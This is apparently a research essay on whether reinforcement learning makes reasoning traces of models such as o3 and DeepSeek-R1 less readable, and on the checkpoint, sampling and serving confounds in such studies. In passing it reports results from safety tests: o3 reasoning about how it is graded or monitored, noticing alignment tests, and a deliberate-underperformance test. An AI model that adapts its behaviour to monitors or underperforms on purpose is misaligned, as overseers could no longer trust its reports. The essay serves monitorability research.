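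Schoen had thought that capabilities RL caused all of the degradation in the released o3's traces. After seeing the earlier checkpoints, he concluded that safety training was largely responsible for the heavy repetition of words like "disclaim" and "illusions", because it was less extreme in the earlier traces. This is somewhat surprising, because the safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the traces themselves, which one might expect to make them tidier.

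The odd vocabulary predates the safety training, however. Excerpts from a late capabilities checkpoint already contain "illusions", "parted" and "vantage" in places where they make little sense, as in "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The excerpts were selected, so they do not show how common such phrases were.

The most quoted examples of o3's unreadable reasoning are therefore poor evidence for the dose-response claim. If someone plotted repetition from the early capabilities checkpoints to the released model and labelled the horizontal axis "amount of RL", the line would rise sharply at the end, and readers would attribute the rise to the wrong training stage.

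Capabilities RL may still have contributed to the repetition. Schoen's comparison is informal, and he notes that it does not prove that fine-tuning has to affect legibility. Safety training might cause heavy repetition only in a model that capabilities RL has already made more likely to use odd words. OpenAI could test this by giving the same safety training to an early and a late capabilities checkpoint. If only the late one became repetitive, the amount of capabilities RL would matter.

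The finding that wording drifted also remains valid, because the drift happened before the safety training. It is evidence that a model's word use can change over the course of capabilities RL, but it is weaker evidence about readability, because the word counts do not measure that.

### Why R1-Zero and R1 are not two doses

We can infer little about the effect of RL from the difference in readability between R1-Zero and R1. The two models share a base model, but their training recipes differ in almost every respect that could affect readability.

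Before starting RL on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand worked examples, which it called cold-start data. To make them, it sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more, using the annotators' versions as examples. DeepSeek instructed this model to translate mixed-language traces into the language of the question. People then checked the results.

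During RL, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language. On an English question, a trace with 90% of its words in English would earn an extra 0.9. DeepSeek found that the reward slightly reduced performance but kept it because people prefer traces in one language. Between R1's two RL stages, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, left after DeepSeek removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

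| | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before RL | none | several thousand rewritten traces |
| Fine-tuning between RL stages | none | about 800,000 examples |
| Reward for using one language | no | yes |
| Rewards based on human preferences | no | yes, in the last 400 steps |
| Sampling temperature during RL | 1.0 | 1.0, then 0.7 |

Any of these differences might explain why R1 is easier to read. It is also unclear how much easier it is, because Jose's average illegibility scores were close, at 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. Since R1 had two stages of RL, a reader could mistake its better score for evidence that more RL makes traces clearer.

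A better comparison is between two intermediate models from R1's own training, which DeepSeek named Dev1 (after the cold-start fine-tuning) and Dev2 (after the first RL stage). Scoring the traces of both would show how readability changed over that stage. But the RL included the language reward, so the result would not apply to purely outcome-based RL. To test that, DeepSeek would have to train a third model from Dev1, using RL without the language reward.

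### When fine-tuning data changes what RL does

Researchers usually account for differences between starting models by subtracting each model's score before RL from its score afterwards. This assumes that RL has much the same effect whatever the starting model. A study of chess presented at ICML 2026 suggests that this assumption can fail.

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 60 million tokens of chess data. They trained one copy on a mixture built around "best move" examples, which give a position and the strongest move with no reasoning. They trained another on a mixture built around "best line" examples, which give the next four to six moves by the two sides and an estimate of how much they gain. They then trained both copies with RL on about 16,000 questions, using a chess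 engine to check the answers.

Before RL, a judge model rated the reasoning of the two copies at 5.0 out of 10 for the best-move model and 4.9 for the best-line model. After RL, the best-move model's score had dropped to 2.2, while the best-line model's was 5.1. Both had become much better at chess. The best-move model often reasoned about one thing and then played another. In one trace, it suggests moving the king to f2, discusses the rooks in general terms, and then answers b2b3, a move it never considered.

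The ratings average how effective the reasoning is, how efficient it is, and how faithful it is, meaning whether it agrees with the move. They do not measure readability, and the trace that ends in b2b3 is in clear English. The judge also measured faithfulness imperfectly. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with one researcher's ratings and 0.43 with another's.

The contrast between the two kinds of data also depends on scale. Dionisopoulos and colleagues ran nine smaller experiments with 15 million tokens of fine-tuning data and half as many RL questions, and the rating fell during RL in all nine. With the smaller best-line mixture, it fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The best-line data seems to have protected the reasoning only in large enough amounts, though all the runs used the same base model.

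The earlier scores were practically the same, so subtracting them would not remove the influence of the fine-tuning data here. The data mattered because it changed what the RL did. If readability works the same way, a decline in one series of checkpoints might not occur in another that had the same RL but different fine-tuning. A study of how the amount of RL affects readability would need to repeat its runs from several starting models before claiming a general effect.

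### Traces inherited from an earlier model

Developers sometimes fine-tune a new model on an older model's traces before starting RL. Some researchers suspect that this step determines much of the new model's style. If so, strange phrases in its traces might be left over from the older model, and clean traces might come from imitating clean examples.

An inherited style is already present at the first checkpoint of a run, so it cannot by itself produce a trend within that run. It is more of a problem when comparing successive models. Newer models have often had more RL than older ones, so if strange phrases build up from one generation to the next, they will appear to increase with the amount of RL.

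R1's training is fairly good evidence that a style learned in fine-tuning can persist through RL. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek wrote the cold-start traces in the first person because it thought users would find them more engaging, and R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero. The habit lasted through two stages of RL, though the second round of fine-tuning may have strengthened it.

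The evidence from OpenAI's models is more ambiguous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published excerpts from the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain some of o3's strange words, including "illusions". METR also noted that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its evaluations to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation, much as o3 did. Training the newer models on o3's traces could explain these similarities, but it is a guess that OpenAI did so. The similarities could also arise if the models share a base model or were trained on similar tasks.

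Inheritance does not explain every case. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning on traces, yet DeepSeek found its traces hard to read. R1-Zero may still have picked up something from other models, because some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. In o3, the new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare in early checkpoints and became common later. Even if o3 had inherited a few of them, something during the run made them spread.

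Fine-tuning a model on readable traces before RL doesn't guarantee readable traces afterward either. R1 was fine-tuned on carefully edited traces before its first RL stage, which included a reward for sticking to one language. But Guo and colleagues describe the resulting checkpoint's output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so they filtered it before the next round of fine-tuning. The output may have been more readable before the RL stage, but without a comparison it is hard to say that RL was the cause.

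A newer model can differ from its predecessor in language mixing. Apollo Research found that non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. The share is more than thirty times higher in the newer model, which probably did not simply inherit its language mixing from GPT-5.

Evidence from Anthropic's Claude models is harder to interpret. Their traces are unusually readable, and Anthropic reportedly fine-tunes new models on traces from earlier ones, whose reasoning was scored directly during RL. This is consistent with the newer models inheriting a readable style. But some of their traces were also reportedly exposed by accident to the system that computes rewards, which could have helped keep them readable.

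A direct test would need one base model and a set of oddly written traces from an older model. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on versions that keep the same steps but put them in plain English. Both copies would then go through the same RL training, with several seeds for each. If the first copy's traces were still much stranger than the second's at the end, inheritance would explain most of the difference. If both became equally strange, RL would be the more likely cause. DeepSeek had the materials for this test when it built R1, since it had both R1-Zero's original traces and the rewritten versions.

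## Choosing checkpoints, questions and example traces

After training, a team chooses which checkpoints to report, which questions to score and which traces to print. Any of these choices can create or hide a trend, even if the team controlled the runs perfectly.

### Picking checkpoints after seeing the scores

The simplest report compares the first checkpoint with the last. If the team chose both before looking at any scores, this gives an unbiased estimate of the total change, but it leaves out everything in between. For example, OpenAI reports that over part of o3's capabilities RL, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. These two figures don't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden. In one of the scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated during training but ended close to where it began,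 so comparing only the endpoints would miss the fluctuation.

The choice of last checkpoint matters even more when another training stage follows. In the log-falsification scenario, o3 reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored in 54.9% of samples at the late capabilities checkpoint, compared with 2.7% for the released model. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Treating the released model as the last RL checkpoint would therefore add a large fall in one scenario and a large rise in the other to the measured effect of RL. The post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* includes both the released o3 and a checkpoint labelled "RL (late)". One reader noticed that the released model scored lower and asked whether safety training had come between the two.

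Picking the worst checkpoint exaggerates a decline. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally readable and their scores differ only because of independent, normally distributed noise. The lowest score will average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or 1.87 with 20 checkpoints. If individual traces vary with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100 and each checkpoint's score is the average of 50 traces, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The worst of ten checkpoints will then score 4.4 points below the mean on average, and the gap between the best and the worst will average 8.7 points. Scoring 500 traces per checkpoint reduces the worst checkpoint's average shortfall from 4.4 points to 1.4.

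The gap also shrinks when the checkpoints' errors are correlated, because a shared error moves all their scores together. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the expected gap for ten checkpoints is 1.54 × √(1 − r) standard deviations, which is 1.09 when r is 0.5 and 0.49 when r is 0.9. Using the same questions for every checkpoint creates some of this correlation.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best reward can bias the result in either direction. If reward and readability both collapse late in a run, the best-reward checkpoint comes from before the collapse and doesn't show the decline. But in the SPAR team's high-temperature runs, nonsense increased while accuracy rose or held steady, so the best-reward checkpoint might be one of the least readable. Reward also peaks at a different step in each run, so comparing best-reward checkpoints does not hold the amount of RL fixed.

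*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of RL methods for reasoning, notes that most papers in its field do not say how they chose their checkpoints. It recalculates the mathematics and coding scores of 24 training configurations under three rules for choosing a checkpoint. Reporting each configuration's best checkpoint, instead of the one at a fixed training budget, added an average of 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. The main results held under all three rules, but several methods that were less than a point apart changed rank.

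One of the three rules was to pick the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so a single row of results could combine scores from three different models. A readability study would make the same mistake if it reported accuracy from one checkpoint and readability from another.

The peak is also hard to identify. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of choosing a checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation questions never gave the best test result in one set of 12 comparisons, though it did so four times in another set. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) could not establish that choosing a checkpoint on a limited set of validation questions was better than keeping the last one. That study concerns imitation rather than RL,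 but it suggests a team may lose little by reporting the final checkpoint.

Researchers who have to pick one checkpoint can choose it on some questions and score it on others. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) splits 100 prompts into two random halves 200 times, each time picking the best of eight checkpoints on one half and scoring it on the other. The checkpoint picked most often matched the one used in the main results in six of seven settings. The held-out scores also matched the published ones, so selection had not noticeably inflated them.

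### Stopped, discarded and restarted runs

Stopping a training run when its output looks bad can exaggerate or hide a decline in readability, depending on which checkpoint the team reports. Suppose readability never changes, but the team stops as soon as a checkpoint scores at least two standard deviations below the known average. With 20 checkpoints and independent noise, the team has a 37% chance of stopping at some point. If it reports the checkpoint that triggered the stop, the series will end with an apparent decline. When readability really does fall, reporting the last checkpoint that looked fine will hide the decline.

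Discarding collapsed runs usually hides a decline. For example, if ten runs start with a readability score of 90, and by step 1,000 four have collapsed to 40 while six are still at 90, the average has dropped to 70. Without the collapsed runs, the average stays at 90. Stopping those four runs at step 600 and plotting only the runs that remain at each step also hides the decline, because the later points include only runs that stayed readable.

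Restarting is harder for an outsider to see. Engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate and continue, then publish a single series of checkpoints whose numbering doesn't show the restart. If the abandoned branch's traces were less readable, the series will understate the decline. Engineers often restart because the reward has collapsed, without looking at the traces, but this still biases the result if runs that lose reward also tend to lose readability.

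A team looking for strange traces may make the opposite mistake. If one run in ten produces strange traces by chance, a team that tries ten seeds has a 65% chance of getting at least one such run. Publishing only that run would make a rare outcome look typical.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial, and they normally count every patient who entered. A readability study can do the same by listing every run that began, including pilot runs with the final recipe, and the reason each one ended. It can also keep the last checkpoint of any stopped run and analyse the data twice, once carrying that checkpoint's score forward to the later steps and once leaving those steps blank. If only one analysis shows a decline, the result depends on what would have happened to the stopped runs.

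### A checkpoint rule to fix in advance

A suitable rule might require researchers to score the starting model and the checkpoints at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the planned steps in every run they start. They would report all the scores and use the average slope across runs as the main result. If the study needs a single trained model, they would use the one at 100%. They would stop a run early only for a technical failure unrelated to its output, and would then resume it from the last saved checkpoint.

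Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, chose checkpoints by a rule that other people can check. They set aside about 10% of their training data and chose the RL checkpoint with the highest reward on it. The test questions came from a separate benchmark. In all the RL runs they report, the chosen checkpoint was the final one. For supervised fine-tuning, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which was the third, second and third of four for their three models.

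Their rule suits their question of whether training can make traces easier to monitor, but it would be a poor choice for testing whether RL reduces readability. The reward depends on monitorability. A response earns 4 points if its answer meets a specified target and its trace openly attributes this to a hint or pressure in the prompt, and loses 2 if only one is true. If monitorability rose and then fell during a run, the rule would tend to pick a checkpoint near the peak, so the results wouldn't show the decline. A study of how the amount of RL affects readability could keep the separate test questions but choose checkpoints by step number.

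Two other papers show how to separate choosing a model from studying a trend. *PragReST* (2026) saves a checkpoint at every step and picks the most accurate on a fresh set of questions, to avoid choosing by hand or defaulting to the last one. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) uses 150 development questions to pick the best checkpoint, step 100 of 125, and fixes that choice before the final test on 945 other questions. But it reports every checkpoint it evaluated when analyzing how training progressed.

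### Scoring only the solved questions

Choosing questions based on the model's answers can also bias a trend. Emmons and colleagues leave out traces that end in a wrong answer. They argue that hard tasks sometimes confuse a model, and that including the resulting poor traces would mix ability into a measure of readability. This exclusion is reasonable for describing one model at one time. But accuracy normally rises during RL, so each checkpoint is scored on a different set of questions.

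Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. At both an early and a late checkpoint, traces have a readability score of 95 on easy questions and 75 on hard ones. The early checkpoint solves 45 easy questions and 5 hard ones. The late checkpoint solves all 50 easy questions and 40 hard ones, including the 5 that the early checkpoint solved.

| Questions scored | Early readability | Late readability |
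|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0 (100 questions) | 85.0 (100 questions) |
| Solved | 93.0 (50) | 86.1 (90) |
| Unsolved | 77.0 (50) | 75.0 (10) |
| Solved at both checkpoints | 93.0 (50) | 93.0 (50) |

No trace has become harder to read, but average readability has fallen by almost 7 points for solved questions and has also fallen for unsolved ones. The 40 newly solved questions average 77.5, which is below the early average for solved questions and slightly above the early average for unsolved ones. Moving them from the unsolved group to the solved group therefore lowers both averages.

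Scoring only correct answers can also hide a decline in readability. If the late checkpoint writes gibberish on 10% of its attempts and gets all of those wrong, this selection removes every garbled trace. The dose-response claim covers all of a model's traces, so a study that excludes the failures tests a narrower claim. Emmons and colleagues could still make a good case for their measure as a safety check, since gibberish that leads to failure is less worrying than unreadable reasoning that works. A model can't carry out a difficult harmful plan with reasoning that fails.

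The mix of solved questions changes between checkpoints, so a study should report readability separately for solved questions, unsolved questions and questions solved at both checkpoints, with the number of questions in each group. Comparing only the questions solved at both checkpoints removes the effect of the changing mix. But these are mostly easier questions, so a decline limited to hard problems may appear only in the scores for all questions.

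One attempt per question is too few to sort questions reliably into these groups. A model with a 50% chance of solving a question at each checkpoint will solve it at both only a quarter of the time. It is better to sample several traces per question and count the question as solved if, say, at least half the answers are correct. The judge should then score every trace on the questions solved at both checkpoints, including traces that end in a wrong answer, because dropping the failures would bring back the original problem.

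Fu and colleagues use a similar remedy. They can calculate monitorability scores only for questions on which the added hint or pressure makes the target answer more likely. Training can change which questions qualify, so they compare each model before and after training on the questions that qualify both times. This makes the comparison fairer, but it covers fewer questions. When they compared the smallest model before and after supervised fine-tuning, they could not calculate a score for one of the 12 tasks.

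### Were o3's strange traces cherry-picked?

Publishing only memorable traces exaggerates a decline in readability if researchers read more traces from late checkpoints than from early ones. Suppose one trace in 1,000 is garbled at every checkpoint. Someone who reads 100 early traces has about a 10% chance of finding a garbled one, while someone who reads 5,000 late traces has about a 99% chance. OpenAI's post on metagaming quotes traces only from the late capabilities checkpoint, so without matching examples from an early one, they are not evidence of a trend.

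In an online discussion, a critic of the claim that RL naturally produces unreadable reasoning argued that the o3 traces the public had seen were extremely selected. The critic guessed that people had chosen about one trace in 1,000 for its strangeness. The critic therefore had very little confidence in any estimate of how common strange traces were in o3 or other closed models.

Another participant replied with word frequencies from a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The participant said the paper shows that "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text. The strange words were also more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests for scheming. In OpenAI's alignment tests, the participant added, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The participant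 also saw little reason for OpenAI to pick unusually strange examples for its own blog.

The critic agreed that the strange words were very common but maintained that the traces people get to read are still selected. The critic suggested that someone who saw "overshadow" scattered through a school mathematics problem might take it for boring filler, whereas it seems more significant in a scenario about deception. Schoen objected that his paper almost always prints randomly chosen examples alongside any selected ones. He also pointed out that it gives the rates for GPQA, a test of ability unrelated to deception.

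The word frequencies are good evidence that the strange vocabulary was common, but they don't show how many traces were hard to read. The 60,000 figure is a ratio, so it depends on how rare the word is in web text. If the word appears there once in 10 million words, the rate in o3's traces would be 6 per 1,000 words. If it appears once in 100 million, the rate would be 0.6 per 1,000. The figure is also a maximum ("up to"), so the average could be much lower.

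A rate of 0.35 per 1,000 tokens is one "Redwood" about every 2,900 tokens. If these were spread evenly, a 10,000-token trace would contain three or four. But the average is the same whether a word appears once in every trace or 1,000 times in one trace out of 1,000. This matters for the released o3 because its traces sometimes repeat the same word many times in a row. The share of traces with at least one strange word would show how widespread such words were.

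Randomly chosen examples test the critic's guess more directly. If only one trace in 1,000 were strange, the chance of finding two or more among ten random traces would be less than one in 20,000, so a few strange examples in a small random sample would be enough to reject the guess. Reading a larger random sample in full would also show how often the odd words stop a reader from following the argument.

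Even a correct estimate for the released o3 would be weak evidence about the effect of more RL, because the model had also had safety training. The counts from OpenAI's capabilities checkpoints are more relevant, but the choice of words to count could bias them. If OpenAI's researchers read mostly late traces when they searched for odd terms by hand, they would have found words that were common late in training and missed odd words that were common early and then disappeared. The counts would then rise during training even if the total amount of odd vocabulary stayed the same.

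To check for this, the researchers could make one list of odd words from early traces and another from an equal number of late traces, then count how often the words on each list appear in a fresh random sample of traces from every checkpoint. If the use of odd words were increasing overall, the count for the late list would rise by more than the count for the early list fell.

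## Generating the traces under identical conditions

A checkpoint's traces depend on the server setup used to run it as well as on its training. A fault in that setup can make an unchanged model write gibberish. This seems to have happened in Jose's 2025 study, which people often cite as evidence that RL makes traces unreadable.

### Jose's study

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose tested ten reasoning models (R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models) and four that he classed as non-reasoning (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1). He removed the answer choices from the GPQA-Diamond questions to make them harder. GPT-4o then graded the traces for illegibility. Jose considered text scoring above 5 difficult to monitor. An R1 passage that scored 8 includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

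R1 averaged 4.30. Traces usually began clearly and their later parts were much more likely to be illegible, but the final answers were always legible. Jose blamed RL after comparing R1 with V3, but the comparison is valid only if the companies hosting the two models ran them properly.

To test QwQ with truncated traces, Jose graded each trace in chunks of about 5,000 characters and cut it where chunks began to score 6 or more. He then required an immediate answer, because QwQ often wrote at least as much new reasoning if allowed to continue. A commenter objected that the 36% rise in wrong answers could come from losing sensible reasoning after the cut. Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results. Smaller chunks preserve some clear text near the cut, but the test still removes any sensible reasoning that came later.

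The commenter proposed deleting only the nonsense and fine-tuning the model on the edited traces so it would get used to the missing words. He was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as illegible as o3's, but had not run the experiment. He had sampled 100 QwQ traces per question and found almost no correlation between a trace's legibility and whether its answer was correct (r = 0.061).

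### The same code with another provider

Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to providers, the companies that host models. The blogger nostalgebraist had often used R1 the same way and found its traces fluent, even on hard questions. Jose's examples looked more like the "token soup" of nearly random words that badly configured servers sometimes produced.

For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three traces per question and GPT-4o as the judge. Jose's configuration had allowed two providers, but every request in his logs went to Targon, which no longer offered R1. The new requests initially went to two other providers, Azure and Novita. Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because R1 reached a length limit before it finished reasoning, so the main rerun used only Novita.

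| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three Novita traces scored as high as 5. The judge's comments on them mention repetition, convoluted chemical naming and some syntax errors. The Targon average matches Jose's published average. However, nostalgebraist counted only about 20% of the Targon traces at 7 or more, compared with Jose's 29.4% above 7, and could not explain the difference.

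The illegibility scores alone don't show which provider was at fault. Jose remembered that the providers with clean traces were labelled as serving a quantized R1, whose numbers had been rounded to save memory. If so, Novita's clean traces might have come from an altered model. But both providers seem to have used the same 8-bit format, and the programmer Simon Willison warns that a host's quantization may not be enough to predict how well its model performs.

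Accuracy is more informative, because a faulty server can easily make a model worse at science but is unlikely to make it better. Novita's rate of incorrect answers was 11.5 percentage points lower, about three times the standard error of the difference, so this is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that Novita's copy was closer to the R1 that DeepSeek released, unless Novita was running a better model. The difference in fully correct answers is only 3.9 points, or about one standard error, so most of the improvement came from wrong answers becoming partially correct.

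Novita's advantage was largest where Targon's traces were least legible. On questions where Targon averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This gap is probably somewhat inflated, because choosing questions by Targon's scores favors those where its three traces happened to go badly. A second attempt with Targon might also have gone better.

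The accuracy difference doesn't identify the fault. DeepSeek's own service no longer offers R1, so nostalgebraist had no official deployment to compare with. It is also unclear why Jose's final answers were always legible, since in nostalgebraist's experience a bad server could garble answers as well as traces.

### What remains of the finding

Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" evidence that bad serving had contaminated his results. He accepted that the study did not properly support some of its claims, and said he should have tested the providers' capabilities instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still thought the study gave some evidence that models make use of illegible reasoning, and that the Qwen results were probably less sensitive to the provider, though he was not confident.

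He also disagreed about how much the accuracy figures prove, because illegible reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it most. nostalgebraist agreed, and said the post claimed only that Targon's gibberish was worse than legible reasoning.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, describes how another researcher tried to reproduce the results by running R1 with Jose's code, again through Novita. The most illegible trace scored 5. To check whether GPT-4o had become more lenient since Jose's study, the researcher had it rescore Jose's original R1 traces. The new scores largely agreed with the old ones, which suggests that the difference came from the traces rather than the judge. Because both reruns used Novita, they don't show how R1 behaves with other providers.

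QwQ's illegibility reproduced in the new run and may have been worse. This makes QwQ better evidence than R1 for the existence claim, though judges disagree about its scores and often penalize coherent passages in Chinese. About 70% of R1's highly illegible traces on Targon ended in a wrong answer, whereas QwQ's legibility was almost unrelated to its accuracy. The comparison is loose because R1's figure mixes easy and hard questions, but it is consistent with R1's illegibility coming from a server fault and QwQ's from the model itself.

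Jose's contrast between V3 and R1 is now weak evidence that RL causes illegibility, because R1 produced almost no illegible text on Novita either. The small gap between R1 and R1-Zero is uncertain because R1's average of 4.30 was probably too high. No provider offers R1-Zero anymore, so checking its score would take more work and money.

### How a server can garble an unchanged model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on 25 August 2025, the company deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers running its Claude models. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should rarely have appeared, and some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters. A researcher who had sampled an early checkpoint before that date and a late one after it might have mistakenly attributed the language mixing to RL.

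Another of Anthropic's problems arose because different parts of the software calculated word probabilities at different numerical precisions. They identified different words as the most likely, so the server sometimes excluded the most likely one. While fixing this, engineers exposed a related fault that appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together).

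Even a correctly working server makes small rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Changing the batch size or the number of processors can change that order. When two words are almost equally likely, these errors can change which one comes next. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another setup it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Once one word differs, the rest of the trace can differ too.

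Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and should in theory give the same text every time. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. Its response length on a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With the 32-bit format FP32, neither accuracy nor length varied.

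Changing the numerical format also changes the text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model's BF16 outputs matched its outputs in FP16, another 16-bit format, only 41% of the time, though repeated BF16 runs matched completely. Rounding differences mostly switch the model between words that both make sense, so they are more likely to add noise to readability scores than to produce gibberish.

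A server fault can create a false trend even if every checkpoint runs on the same server. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing a trace at each token, and the trace never recovers. It would derail 18% of 2,000-token traces and 63% of 10,000-token traces. If RL lengthens the traces, later checkpoints will seem less readable. The fault would also affect the later parts of a trace more than the beginning, and hard questions more than easy ones if the hard ones need longer traces. Jose observed both patterns, so neither is good evidence that RL caused the illegibility.

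### Temperature and prompt format

Temperature can also determine how much nonsense appears in a trace. If p is a word's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

Suppose that at every step, one sensible word has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, and 1,000 nonsense words share the remaining 0.1% equally. A 10,000-token trace will contain about 10 nonsense words at temperature 1 and about 100 at 1.2. At 0.6, only about one trace in 1,000 will contain any. This assumes that one nonsense word doesn't make another more likely, which is probably optimistic.

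Using the same temperature for every checkpoint is necessary but can still mislead. If RL cut the share of nonsense words from 0.1% to 0.01%, the late checkpoint would look clearly better than the early one at temperature 1, but the two would be almost impossible to tell apart at 0.6.

Developers recommend different sampling settings for different models. The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hosting company Together AI passes on a recommendation of 1.0 and warns that lower values can collapse the reasoning trace. The card for *QwQ-32B* recommends 0.6 and sampling from only the 20 to 40 most likely words at each step, to filter out rare ones. The QwQ instructions for the software library PaddleNLP warn that a high presence penalty, which discourages words the model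 has already used, can cause language mixing. A team that raised this penalty to stop a late checkpoint from repeating itself might therefore create a different readability problem.

The chat template, the markup that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, also matters. QwQ's template should also add a tag that opens the reasoning, because without it the model may write no trace at all. Requirements can change between versions of a model. The original R1's card advises against system prompts, but according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page, this update to R1 accepts a system prompt and no longer needs an opening tag to make it reason.

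Identical formatting may be unfair if the starting model is a base model, which may never have learned the markup. Researchers can test the starting model with and without the template. If the readability of its traces changes a lot, part of any apparent effect of RL may come from the model learning the format.

### Traces that stop too soon

If RL lengthens the traces, a fixed limit on response length cuts off more of them at later checkpoints. A judge may mark the truncated traces down for ending mid-sentence, which would exaggerate any decline in readability.

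Truncation can also hide a decline in readability. Suppose a late checkpoint writes 12,000 tokens per trace, with the first 8,000 clear and the rest garbled. A limit of 32,000 tokens keeps the whole trace, a third of which is garbled, but a limit of 8,000 cuts off all the garbled text.

Providers don't always apply the output limit that researchers request. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers on GPQA-Diamond and found that some cut responses short even when the request set a higher limit. Others returned empty or incomplete responses before reaching the limit. Occasionally a model repeated part of its response until it reached the limit. Researchers should count these loops separately, because they may come from the model rather than the provider, and a higher limit would only make the trace longer.

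### How far seeds and settings move results

Epoch AI concluded that the provider was the largest source of variation in test results for open models. It also found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3. Newer models have often had more RL, so researchers may mistake the effects of serving errors for effects of RL.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much test conditions alone can change scores. They tested the accuracy of nine small models on three sets of mathematics problems, but did not measure readability.

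| What they changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed used to sample the answers | standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 points |

The seed has such a large effect partly because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Chance probably explains some of the difference between clusters too. A standard deviation of 6 points between seeds is typical of the reported results on this test. With that much variation, if each of five identical clusters averaged ten runs, the highest and lowest averages would differ by about 4 points.

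These effects were large enough to overturn conclusions about RL. OpenRS is a group of models made by applying RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models under standard conditions, they found no statistically significant improvement. On AIME 2024, for example, one OpenRS model scored 28.9% and its starting model scored 28.7%. A readability study that samples each checkpoint once, under slightly different settings, could be wrong in the same way.

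They recommend using at least ten seeds for small tests and publishing the code, prompts and outputs. They also suggest tuning the temperature separately for each model, which makes sense for measuring each model's best accuracy. But in a study of how the amount of RL affects readability, this would bring back temperature as a confounder, because checkpoints could differ in temperature as well as in RL.

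### A procedure for generating traces

The researchers should run all checkpoints on one server that they control, with the same software, precision, number of processors and batch size. They should also send requests to the different checkpoints in random order. If they sample the early checkpoints on Monday and the late ones on Friday, a fault that starts on Wednesday will look like an effect of RL.

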